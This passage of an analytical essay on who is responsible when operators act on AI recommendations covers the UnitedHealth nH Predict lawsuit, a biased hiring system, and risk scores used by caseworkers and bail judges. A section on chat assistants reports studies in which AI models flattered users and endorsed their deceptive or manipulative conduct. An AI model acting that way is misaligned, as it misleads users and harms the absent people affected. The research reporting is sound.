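Several American families are suing the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a system that predicts how long patients need care after they leave hospital. Their relatives had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. nH Predict comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020 for $2.5 billion. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of about six million other patients.

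The first plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. Potter (2026), a prominent critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the nH Predict algorithm determined that he was done. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. UnitedHealth accepts that it didn't cover the later care, but denies that nH Predict made the decision.

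In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. They say the company aimed to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. For a single predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. They also allege that when patients and doctors asked to see the predictions, employees told them the information was proprietary.

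The best-known allegation is that UnitedHealth knew the system had an "error rate" of 90%. This figure comes from the families' claim that over 90% of denials are reversed when patients challenge them, not from a test of the predictions. They allege this "upon information and belief", meaning that they think it's true but don't claim direct knowledge. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures were right, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals, which patients would almost always win, but we would still know almost nothing about the other 998 denials. The patients who appealed may have had unusually strong cases, or many of the others may have had equally strong cases but been too ill to appeal.

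The 0.2% figure is doubtful too, because the complaint takes it from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, so insurers reversed roughly one refusal in ten. That's a serious problem, but it isn't evidence of a 90% error rate, and the figures cover many insurers and many kinds of care.

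UnitedHealth says the families have misunderstood what nH Predict is for. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool that helps families and staff prepare for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and can approve care but can't refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether Medicare's rules cover a patient's stay, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors. UnitedHealth says only these doctors refuse coverage, and they review each case individually without relying on nH Predict. A spokesperson for Optum, a part of UnitedHealth, has publicly made the same denial, Becker’s reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

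Even if all of this is true, nH Predict could still affect who loses coverage. UnitedHealth Group says coordinators also use it to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs to stay. At each review, the coordinator may refer the case to a doctor, who may end coverage. A patient with a short predicted stay could therefore risk losing coverage earlier than a similar patient with a long one, even if the doctor never looked at either prediction. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgment, and that Medicare requires regular assessments anyway. How much the prediction matters depends on how often coordinators depart from it and what happens to them when they do.

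The *Order* of 9 March 2026 from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the nH Predict algorithm in 2019. But naviHealth also brought in its own reviewers and procedures, so the algorithm may not have caused the increase. A higher rate also doesn't show by itself that the additional denials were wrong.

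Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, use the case to ask whether the engineers, the company, the case managers or the AI system should be blamed. The answer depends heavily on the disputed facts. If the families are right about the 1% target and the discipline, the prediction was in effect a command, and the managers who enforced it bear most of the responsibility. The engineers might have a good defence if they built a planning tool that someone else turned into a limit on payments. Their defence would be much weaker if, as the families allege, the tool's creator intended it to save insurers money in this way. If UnitedHealth is right, its doctors made the refusals and are responsible for them, and the company is responsible for how it trained and evaluated those doctors.

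The US District Court for the District of Minnesota must decide a narrower question, whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the families continue with claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the contract implies. UnitedHealth's plan documents say that clinical staff and doctors make coverage decisions, and the families must show that it broke such terms. The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the purpose of nH Predict, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and the evaluation and discipline of coordinators, but not the source code or the data. The court left open whether the tool determines coverage, which the parties must argue later.

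On 1 September 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to change its formal answer to the complaint, and gave the families until 14 October to name their expert witnesses. On 4 September the company filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). It again denies the central allegations and adds a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that challenge prices filed with a regulator. The court had not yet certified a class, which would allow the families to sue on behalf of other patients.

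UnitedHealth could win this case without showing that nH Predict served patients' interests. If doctors made every refusal, the company may have kept its contractual promise even if the predictions led to earlier reviews that saved it money.

### Chat assistants and people who are absent

General chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often advise people on how to treat a partner, an employee or a child. The user is the operator here, and the assistant is supposed to help the user, so the traditional idea of advice seems to apply again. But the result also affects the partner, employee or child.

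Instead of hiring a consultant, Marek's manager could have described the fourteen double payments to a chat assistant and asked whether to dismiss Marek. The assistant would have only the manager's version of events. Unlike the consultant, it couldn't visit the accounts desk, and Marek couldn't correct the story because he wouldn't know about the conversation. The assistant could still ask whether anyone else uses Marek's login, or recommend hearing his side first. If it simply praised the manager for taking a firm line, it would make a one-sided story more convincing.

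In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. People who got flattering responses became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

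These experiments measured only what people said they would do, and nobody heard from the other person in the conflict. But the preference for flattery is troubling, because a developer who trains a model to produce answers that users rate highly can foresee that it will tend to take the user's side. The user may enjoy this, and the other person doesn't get to rate the answers.

An assistant that hears only one side of a conflict can still be fair. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Those who reply also hear only one side, yet they often tell the poster they were in the wrong. The paper also tested models with both sides of moral conflicts, and in 48% of cases the models told whichever person was asking that they weren't in the wrong. So a husband and wife could each consult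 the same assistant about the same argument and each become more certain that the other should apologise. Newer models may do better, but testing an assistant with both sides of a story seems a good way to check.

### What developers have written about third parties

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Its 2025 versions instruct models not to flatter users or simply agree with them, and restrict what models may do with private information about other people. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance on supporting users' real-world relationships, mainly to keep users from becoming isolated or depending too much on the assistant. This guidance may also help a user's family, but it exists chiefly for the user's sake.

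OpenAI said in August 2025 that when someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT shouldn't give a direct answer but should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons. This rightly leaves the decision to the user, but it protects the boyfriend only if the questions bring in his point of view, since a list of pros and cons can be as one-sided as a direct answer.

Anthropic deals with third parties more directly in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude acts on from everyone else. If Claude negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent their interests. When what a user wants conflicts with the wellbeing of others, Anthropic compares Claude to a builder who gives clients what they want but follows the safety codes that protect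 other people. This approach is closer to Stewart's view of moral advice than to the loyalty a patient expects from a sepsis alert.

The constitution also holds Claude to a stricter standard for harms it causes directly than for harms that occur through someone else's free choice. This distinction resembles the argument that the consultant only advised. It's reasonable for general information, since few people who learn how locks work become burglars. It's less reasonable when a user asks what to do about a particular person and plainly intends to follow the answer. If Blomberg is right, responsibility then depends on how foreseeable the harm is, and the user's freedom to ignore the advice doesn't make the harm much less foreseeable.

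Another part of the constitution suits such cases better. Since Claude usually can't check what users tell it, Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best overall. Suppose 1,000 managers describe a clerk who seems to have paid suppliers twice, and 100 of the clerks are innocent. If the assistant recommends dismissal and the managers comply, 100 innocent people lose their jobs. If it recommends first asking the clerk who else used the login, the 900 managers whose clerks are guilty lose perhaps half an hour each. As with a sepsis threshold, someone has to weigh one mistake against the other. Developers largely do this when they train the assistant, so they are responsible for how it tends to respond. Each manager is responsible for what he does to his clerk.

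## What the operator must know before acting

Operators who follow an AI system's advice often know what they are doing under one description but not under another. A manager who dismisses a clerk on such advice knows that he is dismissing someone, but he may not know that the clerk is innocent. Whether he meets the epistemic condition for responsibility (knowing what he is doing) therefore depends on how we describe his act.

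Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that an operator often can't be responsible for acting on a recommendation unless she can find out the reasons behind it. By "responsible" they mean open to praise or blame, which is more than being answerable in Duff's sense.

### Herbert and April

Herbert is a hiring manager, and April, a Black woman, applies for an important post he has to fill. The company's system recommends excluding her because its model is biased against Black women. Herbert doesn't know about the bias. The system is accredited, so he has good grounds to think it's fair, and he follows the recommendation.

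The argument goes roughly like this:

1. When an AI-supported decision seriously wrongs someone, there should be a person whom she can properly blame.
2. If the system decides alone, there often won't be one.
3. So a human should often make the final decision, and the system should only recommend.
4. That human is directly responsible for an act only if she is in a position to know it under the relevant descriptions.
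5. An operator who can't find out why the system recommended something often isn't in that position.
6. So the operator often needs an explanation, and an explanation that gives reasons suits the purpose best.

Baum and colleagues give two reasons for the first step. One is that Herbert will take more care if he can expect blame. The other is justice, which they illustrate by comparing April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. Berta can't justly blame anyone, but many people set up and used the system that harmed April, and it seems she should be able to demand an admission and an apology from one of them.

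On the second step, they accept that the developer or the company's managers may sometimes be to blame. But these people may have been unable to foresee the particular output. Developers often can't test for bias because they lack data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, and good overall statistics can hide bias. Even the least biased system anyone could build might treat a few applicants unfairly, and its makers would then have done nothing wrong.

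If Thompson is right that people can be to blame for a kind of mistake they should have expected, the point about foresight is weaker than it looks, because bias is one of the best-known faults of hiring software. The point about the best possible system raises a different doubt. If Herbert would be more biased than the system, April might well prefer a fairer process to a person she can blame. Similarly, Baum and colleagues think a responsibility gap may be acceptable with self-driving cars if the cars are clearly safer than human drivers and there's no time to hand over control, though they expect such exceptions to be fairly rare.

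The third step also requires a human who really decides. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, looked at employers who use automated recruitment tools. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of these employers thought the tools only supported their decisions, but in practice they were using the tools to make solely automated ones, so no person really decided on the applicant. The Article 22C safeguards apply to such decisions if they are significant.

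The fourth and fifth steps are the most important in the argument. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. Given the accreditation, his ignorance isn't his fault. So on this account he isn't responsible for the discrimination.

The manager would have known that April's race and sex counted against her if the system had shown him. If it had shown that it relied on her university, hobbies and postcode instead, he might still have become suspicious, because he could have noticed that the university was historically Black and then checked how the system ranked similar applicants. A decent manager who discovered the discrimination would keep April in the running, and there would be nothing to blame him for. The explanation would therefore probably benefit April mainly because it could prevent the wrong, not because it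 would give her someone to resent.

### When Herbert disagrees with the system

In a second version, Herbert reviews the top ten applications himself and puts April among the best three, but the system doesn't. She has more relevant experience than most, great grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and work experience abroad. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, so he has to take the disagreement seriously. The model may be biased, or its ranking may reflect a pattern he missed, such as a tendency for people with this combination of strengths to soon leave for better jobs.

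Herbert wants to hire the best person but doesn't know whether keeping April serves that aim, so Baum and colleagues think that either choice would be arbitrary. He would have the same problem if he wanted to damage the company by hiring the worst person. They conclude that he isn't directly responsible for what he decides, and that this creates a dilemma for anyone who pairs a human with an opaque system. The recommendation is pointless if the human and the system agree, but if they disagree and the human is unsure, it undermines the responsibility that the human was there to bear.

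This argument seems too strong. People often have to choose without knowing which option is right, and we blame them for taking bad risks. Herbert knows that he may be wronging April if he drops her, and he has options besides obeying or overriding the system. He could interview four people instead of three, which would take the firm an hour or two, or ask a colleague to read her application. If he drops her without doing either, he is to blame for not checking, although he still hasn't knowingly discriminated. The argument is more convincing when the operator has no time and no easy way to find out more, which is truer of a nurse on a busy night than of Herbert.

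### Relying on a track record

Herbert could also ask how often he and the system have been right. Suppose the system judges 90% of applicants correctly, Herbert judges 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The results for 1,000 applicants would be as follows.

| | Herbert right | Herbert wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System right | 720 | 180 |
| System wrong | 80 | 20 |

Herbert and the system disagree about 260 applicants, and the system is right about 180 of them, or 69%, so Herbert has a reason to defer to it when they disagree. They agree about the other 740 and are right about 720 of those, or about 97%, so he can reasonably spend less effort on them.

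Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a track record can help in this way. But they add that the human and the system may have equally good records, in which case the records give no reason to prefer either one, and that a record can be hard to establish. The second problem arises in hiring, because a firm rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done.

In medicine, many writers think an AI system's good record is enough to justify acting on its advice. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review of the ethical debate, found 27 papers that argue against a general requirement of explainability and 17 that argue for one. A leading argument against it, which London made in 2019, is that it sets a double standard, because doctors prescribe some drugs that trials show to work although nobody understands how. Durán and Jongsma similarly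 argue that doctors need justification for what they do, and that a sufficiently reliable system can provide it. The review also reports that defenders of the requirement reply that the evidence for AI systems is more likely to be confounded than the evidence for drugs.

The objection seems right about justification but addresses only part of the argument. In the first version of the case, Herbert was already justified in relying on the system, and he still didn't know that he was discriminating. A good track record gives an operator an excuse when the system turns out to be wrong. That is acceptable to people who care mainly about getting more decisions right, but not to those who agree with Baum and colleagues that April is owed someone to blame.

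### Whether the record applies to this person

A system can have an excellent record and still be useless for the case at hand. The philosopher Babushkina imagines that you have to decide whether to adopt an animal you can't see, and you will take it home only if it's a dog. All you have is the output of a system that distinguishes wolf-like dogs from wolves, with a reported "high success rate". Without your knowledge, the model relies on the background, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. Its success rate holds only for pictures composed like those in the training set, so it might well classify a wolf on a lawn as a dog.

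The same can happen with people. Suppose the hiring system is right about only 60% of applicants like April, while Herbert is still right about 80%. Out of 1,000 such applicants, the two would disagree about 440, and the system would be right about only 120 of those, or 27%. Herbert should trust his own judgment in these cases, but he couldn't tell that from the system's overall accuracy. If one applicant in twenty is like April, a system that is right about 92% of the others is still about 90% accurate overall.

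Operators need to know two things about a recommendation besides the system's general accuracy. The first is whether anyone has tested the system on people like the person being treated. The developer or the deploying institution has to find that out, because a nurse can't run a validation study while caring for patients. The second is whether the system lacked relevant information about that person, which often only the operator can see. Adam Hart had to look at his patient, notice the dialysis catheter and know what it meant, but he didn't need to understand the sepsis model.

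Baum and colleagues mention a case in which the system and the operator each have incomplete information, and the recommendation looks terrible only when someone combines the two. An operator who can't see what the system relied on can't combine them, and it seems wrong to blame her for the result.

### Explanations in terms of reasons

Baum and colleagues distinguish facts that really favour an action from the considerations that move someone to do it, which may be false. For example, spinach isn't a good source of iron, but someone who believes it is may eat it for that reason. Baum and colleagues think an explanation of a recommendation should give the considerations that led to it, including mistaken ones, so that the operator can spot the mistakes. On their account, a piece of information is one of the system's reasons if it plays the right part in producing the output, which doesn't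 assume that a hiring model, for instance, is aware of anything.

If Herbert has the system's reasons, he can work out where he and the system differ. They may differ on a fact. If the system's data show less experience than he thinks April has, he can check her CV. They may also differ on what a fact implies. Suppose Herbert and the system both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and both give April no credit for having studied there. The system also counts the bribe against her as evidence of poor integrity, but Herbert, who has few scruples, thinks a rich, well-connected family would be good for business.

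This example also shows why Baum and colleagues prefer reasons to a popular alternative, the counterfactual explanation. One such explanation might be that the system would have recommended April if her mother hadn't bribed Yale. From this, Herbert can't tell whether the bribe cancelled the value of the degree, counted against April in its own right, or both. He needs to know because he agrees with the first reason and rejects the second.

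A complex model may contain nothing that corresponds to such reasons, or may contain them in a form that nobody can understand. Baum and colleagues suggest approximating the reasons. LIME, an existing method, builds a simpler model that behaves like the original on inputs similar to the case in question, and then explains the simpler model. For example, if LIME highlighted the snow in a picture that the system had labelled "wolf", you would know not to trust the label.

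An explanation that only approximates how a system works can be wrong about why the system produced its output. Critics in the medical debate call such explanations "fool's gold" because they create a false sense of security, and Da Silva warns that they could supply justifications for biased decisions. Baum and colleagues point out that people's explanations of human actions also simplify far more complex processes and are still useful.

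How much an inaccurate explanation matters depends on what Herbert uses it for. Suppose the screen shows April's three job changes in five years as the reason for her low rank. She did change jobs that often, but her postcode is what lowered her rank. Herbert can confirm the job changes and decide whether they matter, so the explanation may help him choose well. But it won't help him discover the discrimination, and it may stop him from looking for it. He could test the explanation by checking how the system ranked white applicants who had changed jobs as often. If he has no reason to do so, and the developer presented the explanation as the real cause without checking, the developer is to blame for misleading him.

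Some writers conclude that hospitals should use only models that are simple enough to understand directly, such as decision trees. Others object that simple models are less accurate, though it's disputed how often that is true. Experiments are also needed to find out whether explanations improve operators' decisions.

### The duty to inquire in English law

English law has a rule about what public authorities must find out before they act. It comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, reported in 1977. A newly elected council dropped a plan to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives, so it had to select pupils for the grammar schools before the new school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State decided the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

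As Huq explains, Lord Diplock considered whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether the selection procedure would be satisfactory. The Secretary of State knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* (2023) quotes a modern name for the resulting rule, the "duty of sufficient inquiry".

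The duty to inquire isn't very demanding. In a 2014 case, *Plantagenet Alliance*, the court said it is mainly for the authority to decide what to ask and how far to pursue it. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. The missing information must be so important that the decision is irrational without it, not just information it would have been sensible to seek. The Court of Appeal added in 2019 that the more discretion an authority has, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

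In December 2026, Huq argued that when AI materially influences an official decision, the authority's duty to inquire should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. How much the authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the usual rationality standard is sufficient for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is sufficient, because the more an authority relies on a system, the less rational it is for the authority to know nothing about it.

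The Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, describes a tool the Home Office has used to give visa applications a risk rating, which strongly affected their outcome. Suppose an authority with a similar tool had asked the supplier only for an overall accuracy figure. A court might accept that a reasonable authority could stop there. Under Craig's closer review, it would be more likely to ask whether the figure held for applicants from the claimant's country, which is what the claimant needs to know.

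Huq's view isn't settled law. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* notes that the courts had yet to apply the principles that might regulate automation bias. But lawyers are already giving similar advice. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain the source or quality of its key inputs.

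The best moral feature of the duty is that it falls on the authority. A visa officer can't audit a model, but her department can. If the department didn't, she has a better excuse than it does. But the legal standard is too low to settle who deserves blame, because an authority can act rationally enough to win in court and still have failed to ask an obvious question about the people it was assessing.

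### The American rule on independent review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software's recommendations affects whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises clinicians from regulation as a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals from the body, it must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to health professionals. It must also be intended to let them independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they treat a patient.

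The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its current guidance on these criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on 29 January 2026. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it describes what the agency expects from software that claims the exemption. The software or its labelling should state in plain language who the intended users and patients are, what inputs the software uses, and how the developer built and tested the algorithm. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data behind the algorithm represent their patients. The output should also flag anything missing or unexpected in the patient's record. Much of this information helps clinicians judge whether the software suits a particular patient, rather than how reliable it is in general.

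One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and tells doctors what the program is for and how well it performed overall. The agency says the program still fails the fourth criterion because doctors can't tell which information it takes from the patient's record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

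Urgent software also fails, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA adds that time pressure makes automation bias worse, and its guidance lists a sepsis alert as an example of a device. The agency thinks someone in the position of the nurse in the sepsis case probably can't check the alert's reasoning before acting on it. This supports her excuse, but it doesn't settle whether she was to blame.

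If a product fails the criterion, the FDA oversees it as a device rather than banning it. In effect, developers can either let clinicians check the basis for the product's advice or let a regulator check the product. But the regulator's check often doesn't establish a good track record, so the rule falls short of a sensible compromise between Baum and colleagues and their critics. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

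The criterion also concerns what the software is *intended* to make possible, so a developer can satisfy it by supplying all the right information, even if a hospital then gives doctors so many patients that nobody reads it. In that case the hospital, not the developer, has left the doctors unable to check the advice.

The FDA is considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the agency's discussion paper looks at how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to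 evaluate them. The providers have an interest in saying so, but they are right that makers should be responsible for general reliability. They are less convincing if they mean that a doctor needn't ask whether the output suits her patient.

### When ignoring good advice is blameworthy

Operators can also do harm by ignoring a correct recommendation. Kempt and colleagues, cited in the review of the medical debate, argue that clinicians have a duty to consider a beneficial system's advice but may responsibly reject it if they can give reasons. On this view, a nurse does wrong by dismissing a sepsis alert unread, but may reject it after examining the patient and recording another likely cause for his fever, even if he turns out to have sepsis.

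An operator needs a good reason to reject a system's advice. An explanation makes bad advice easier to reject, but it also leaves him with less excuse for rejecting good advice. Suppose a hiring system explains that it ranked a candidate, April, low because of a bribe, and the operator, Herbert, hires her anyway for her family's connections. If she later behaves dishonestly at work, he can't plead ignorance, because he knew about the bribe from the explanation.

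A nurse can't justify ignoring an alert just because most are false. At the looser of the two sepsis thresholds considered earlier, skipping a ten-minute examination means accepting a nearly one-in-five chance of missing a deadly illness. (If she gets more alerts than she has time for, the hospital is responsible for the ones she misses.) But if the alert recommends starting fluids, the same odds are a good reason to examine the patient first.

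An operator who has only a hunch is harder to judge. If Herbert always followed his own view, he would misjudge 200 of 1,000 applicants, compared with 100 if he always followed the system. So a general habit of overriding it would be hard to defend, even though he would be right in 80 of the 260 disagreements. His hunch may reflect something real that he can't put into words, so he has reason to look at the application again. If he finds nothing and the system has a good record with similar applicants, he should probably defer to it. If he overrides it anyway, an applicant who loses the job as a result can fairly ask him why.

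## How operators respond to recommendations in practice

Herbert and the nurse ought to check the advice they get, but if hardly anyone in their position does, it may be unfair to blame them much for failing to. Researchers' observations of how caseworkers, judges and doctors use advice about other people help show what we can expect of an operator.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information suggests it is wrong. According to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors who use decision software. The opposite tendency, to reject sound advice from an algorithm, is often called algorithm aversion.

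How often operators follow advice doesn't show whether they rely on it too much or too little. A nurse who follows 95 alerts out of 100 may be deferring to the system, or the alerts may be good and she would have done the same without them. To detect automation bias, researchers need cases in which they know the advice was wrong. They can add deliberate errors in experiments with doctors, but they usually can't when studying courts and child-protection agencies, so there they compare cases in which the operator saw the advice with similar cases in which she didn't.

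### Caseworkers and risk scores

Caseworkers decide whether to investigate reports that a child may be in danger, and they often decide wrongly. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, calculate that most children in California who were confirmed as victims of maltreatment for the first time had been reported before, but without an investigation.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied the decisions of child welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado. They transcribed 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports for about 12 minutes each. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20. A model calculated the score from 460 predictors, drawn from records of earlier contact with the agency and use of public benefits, to estimate the child's chance of being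 placed in care outside the home within two years. That chance was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. Teams with access to the score discussed each report first, then looked at the score and made their final decision.

The score rarely changed that decision. When it matched the workers' own judgment, they noted this and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question such a score. Scores in the middle frustrated the workers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called mid-range scores useless. Their frustration was partly reasonable, because the predicted risk differs only moderately across the middle of the scale. But the screen also showed the predicted percentage for each score, and the workers discussed only the score.

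The workers paid more attention to very high and very low scores, but usually found reasons to discount them if they disagreed. They said that the model put too much weight on a family's history or on particular risks such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. Some of these explanations were good. The model didn't use the new report, so it couldn't take account of a fresh injury. Others were guesses. Several workers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the model didn't use criminal records.

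Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one case, a team had decided not to pursue a report of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team saw a score of 20 and contacted the colleagues who were already dealing with the child.

A statistical test also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but this is weaker evidence than the transcripts because the sample was small. The estimate is compatible with a ten-point increase in the score raising the odds of an investigation by about 80% or cutting them by more than half. The workers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new, so they may have used it differently later.

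Larger experiments suggest that scores can help even if operators use them selectively. Grimon and Mills randomly gave teams access to a score for some of 4,681 reported families. They found that access reduced child injuries by 29% and that workers became better at examining other information the algorithm emphasised. The children may have benefited partly because the score led workers to read the file more carefully.

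*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a score, they placed more of the children at highest predicted risk in foster care and arranged more services for them. They changed little for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. This makes it hard to criticise the Douglas County workers for ignoring a score of 12. Their response to very high scores is more worrying. One team decided not to investigate possible neglect despite a score of 19, because the boy didn't sound malnourished and had soap to wash with. The team may have been right about him, but teams that routinely dismiss a score of 19 will probably miss some children who need help.

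### Bail decisions in Wisconsin and Utah

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran what *Man and machine* (2026) describes as the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions. The judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment scores the person's risk from their age and criminal history, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that court staff numbered the cases in order of arrival and gave the judge a printout of the scores and recommendation only for even-numbered cases.

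Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial.

| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released someone for whom the system recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge required cash bail when the system recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

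The judge agreed with three-quarters of the recommendations, but seeing them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Most of the decisions that matched would have been the same anyway, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show how heavily the judge relied on the recommendations. For the same reason, an official who agrees with a score 98 times out of 100 isn't necessarily deferring to it.

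It's harder to tell whether the recommendations improved the decisions. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done after release on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues get round this as follows:

1. In each group of cases, some unknown share *s* of people would commit no new crime if the judge released them on a signature.
2. The share who face cash bail unnecessarily is *s* minus the share whom the judge releases and who commit no crime.
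3. Random assignment makes *s* about the same in both groups.
4. So when we subtract one group's share of unnecessary bail from the other's, *s* cancels out, and we can compare the two without knowing it.

The comparison showed no significant change in the judge's accuracy. If the court had applied every recommendation, it would have required unnecessary cash bail more often. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues prefer the judge's own decisions to the system's as long as an unnecessary cash bail is at least about a third as bad as a release that leads to a violent offence. These interim results cover around 40% of the trial's cases, but so far they give no reason to criticise the judge for overriding the system so often.

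*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges decide from written files without a hearing. The system was more lenient than the judges. Judges imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the score, and in 46.1% when they did. Among only the cases where the system recommended release, judges imposed cash bail in about 80% without the score and 72% with it, so they were plainly not deferring to the system.

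It is less clear whether the judges were rejecting sound advice. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what will happen if the judge releases someone, but not whether cash bail would prevent it. If a defendant is equally likely to be arrested again with or without cash bail, imposing it harms him and protects nobody. A judge who believes the score therefore still has to work out whether cash bail would reduce the risk.

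*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that it lacked, and to have reacted less to dramatic recent events. So permission to override is valuable to a defendant mainly if the judge has a good reason to use it.

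### Whether recommendations shield judges from blame

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines whether a recommendation can change decisions even when it gives judges no new information. Bail judges in Kentucky decided cases over the phone in a few minutes. A court officer could tell them whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law began to recommend release without money bail for every defendant rated low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, and judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

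In a sample of about 131,000 cases, Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who didn't. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for the low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a baseline of 31%. Another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level, might explain some of this rise. Albright estimates that judges already did this in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, she finds that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk.

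She also looked at people on minor charges with no risk factors. Judges could easily see without a checklist that these people were low-risk, yet the share released without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points.

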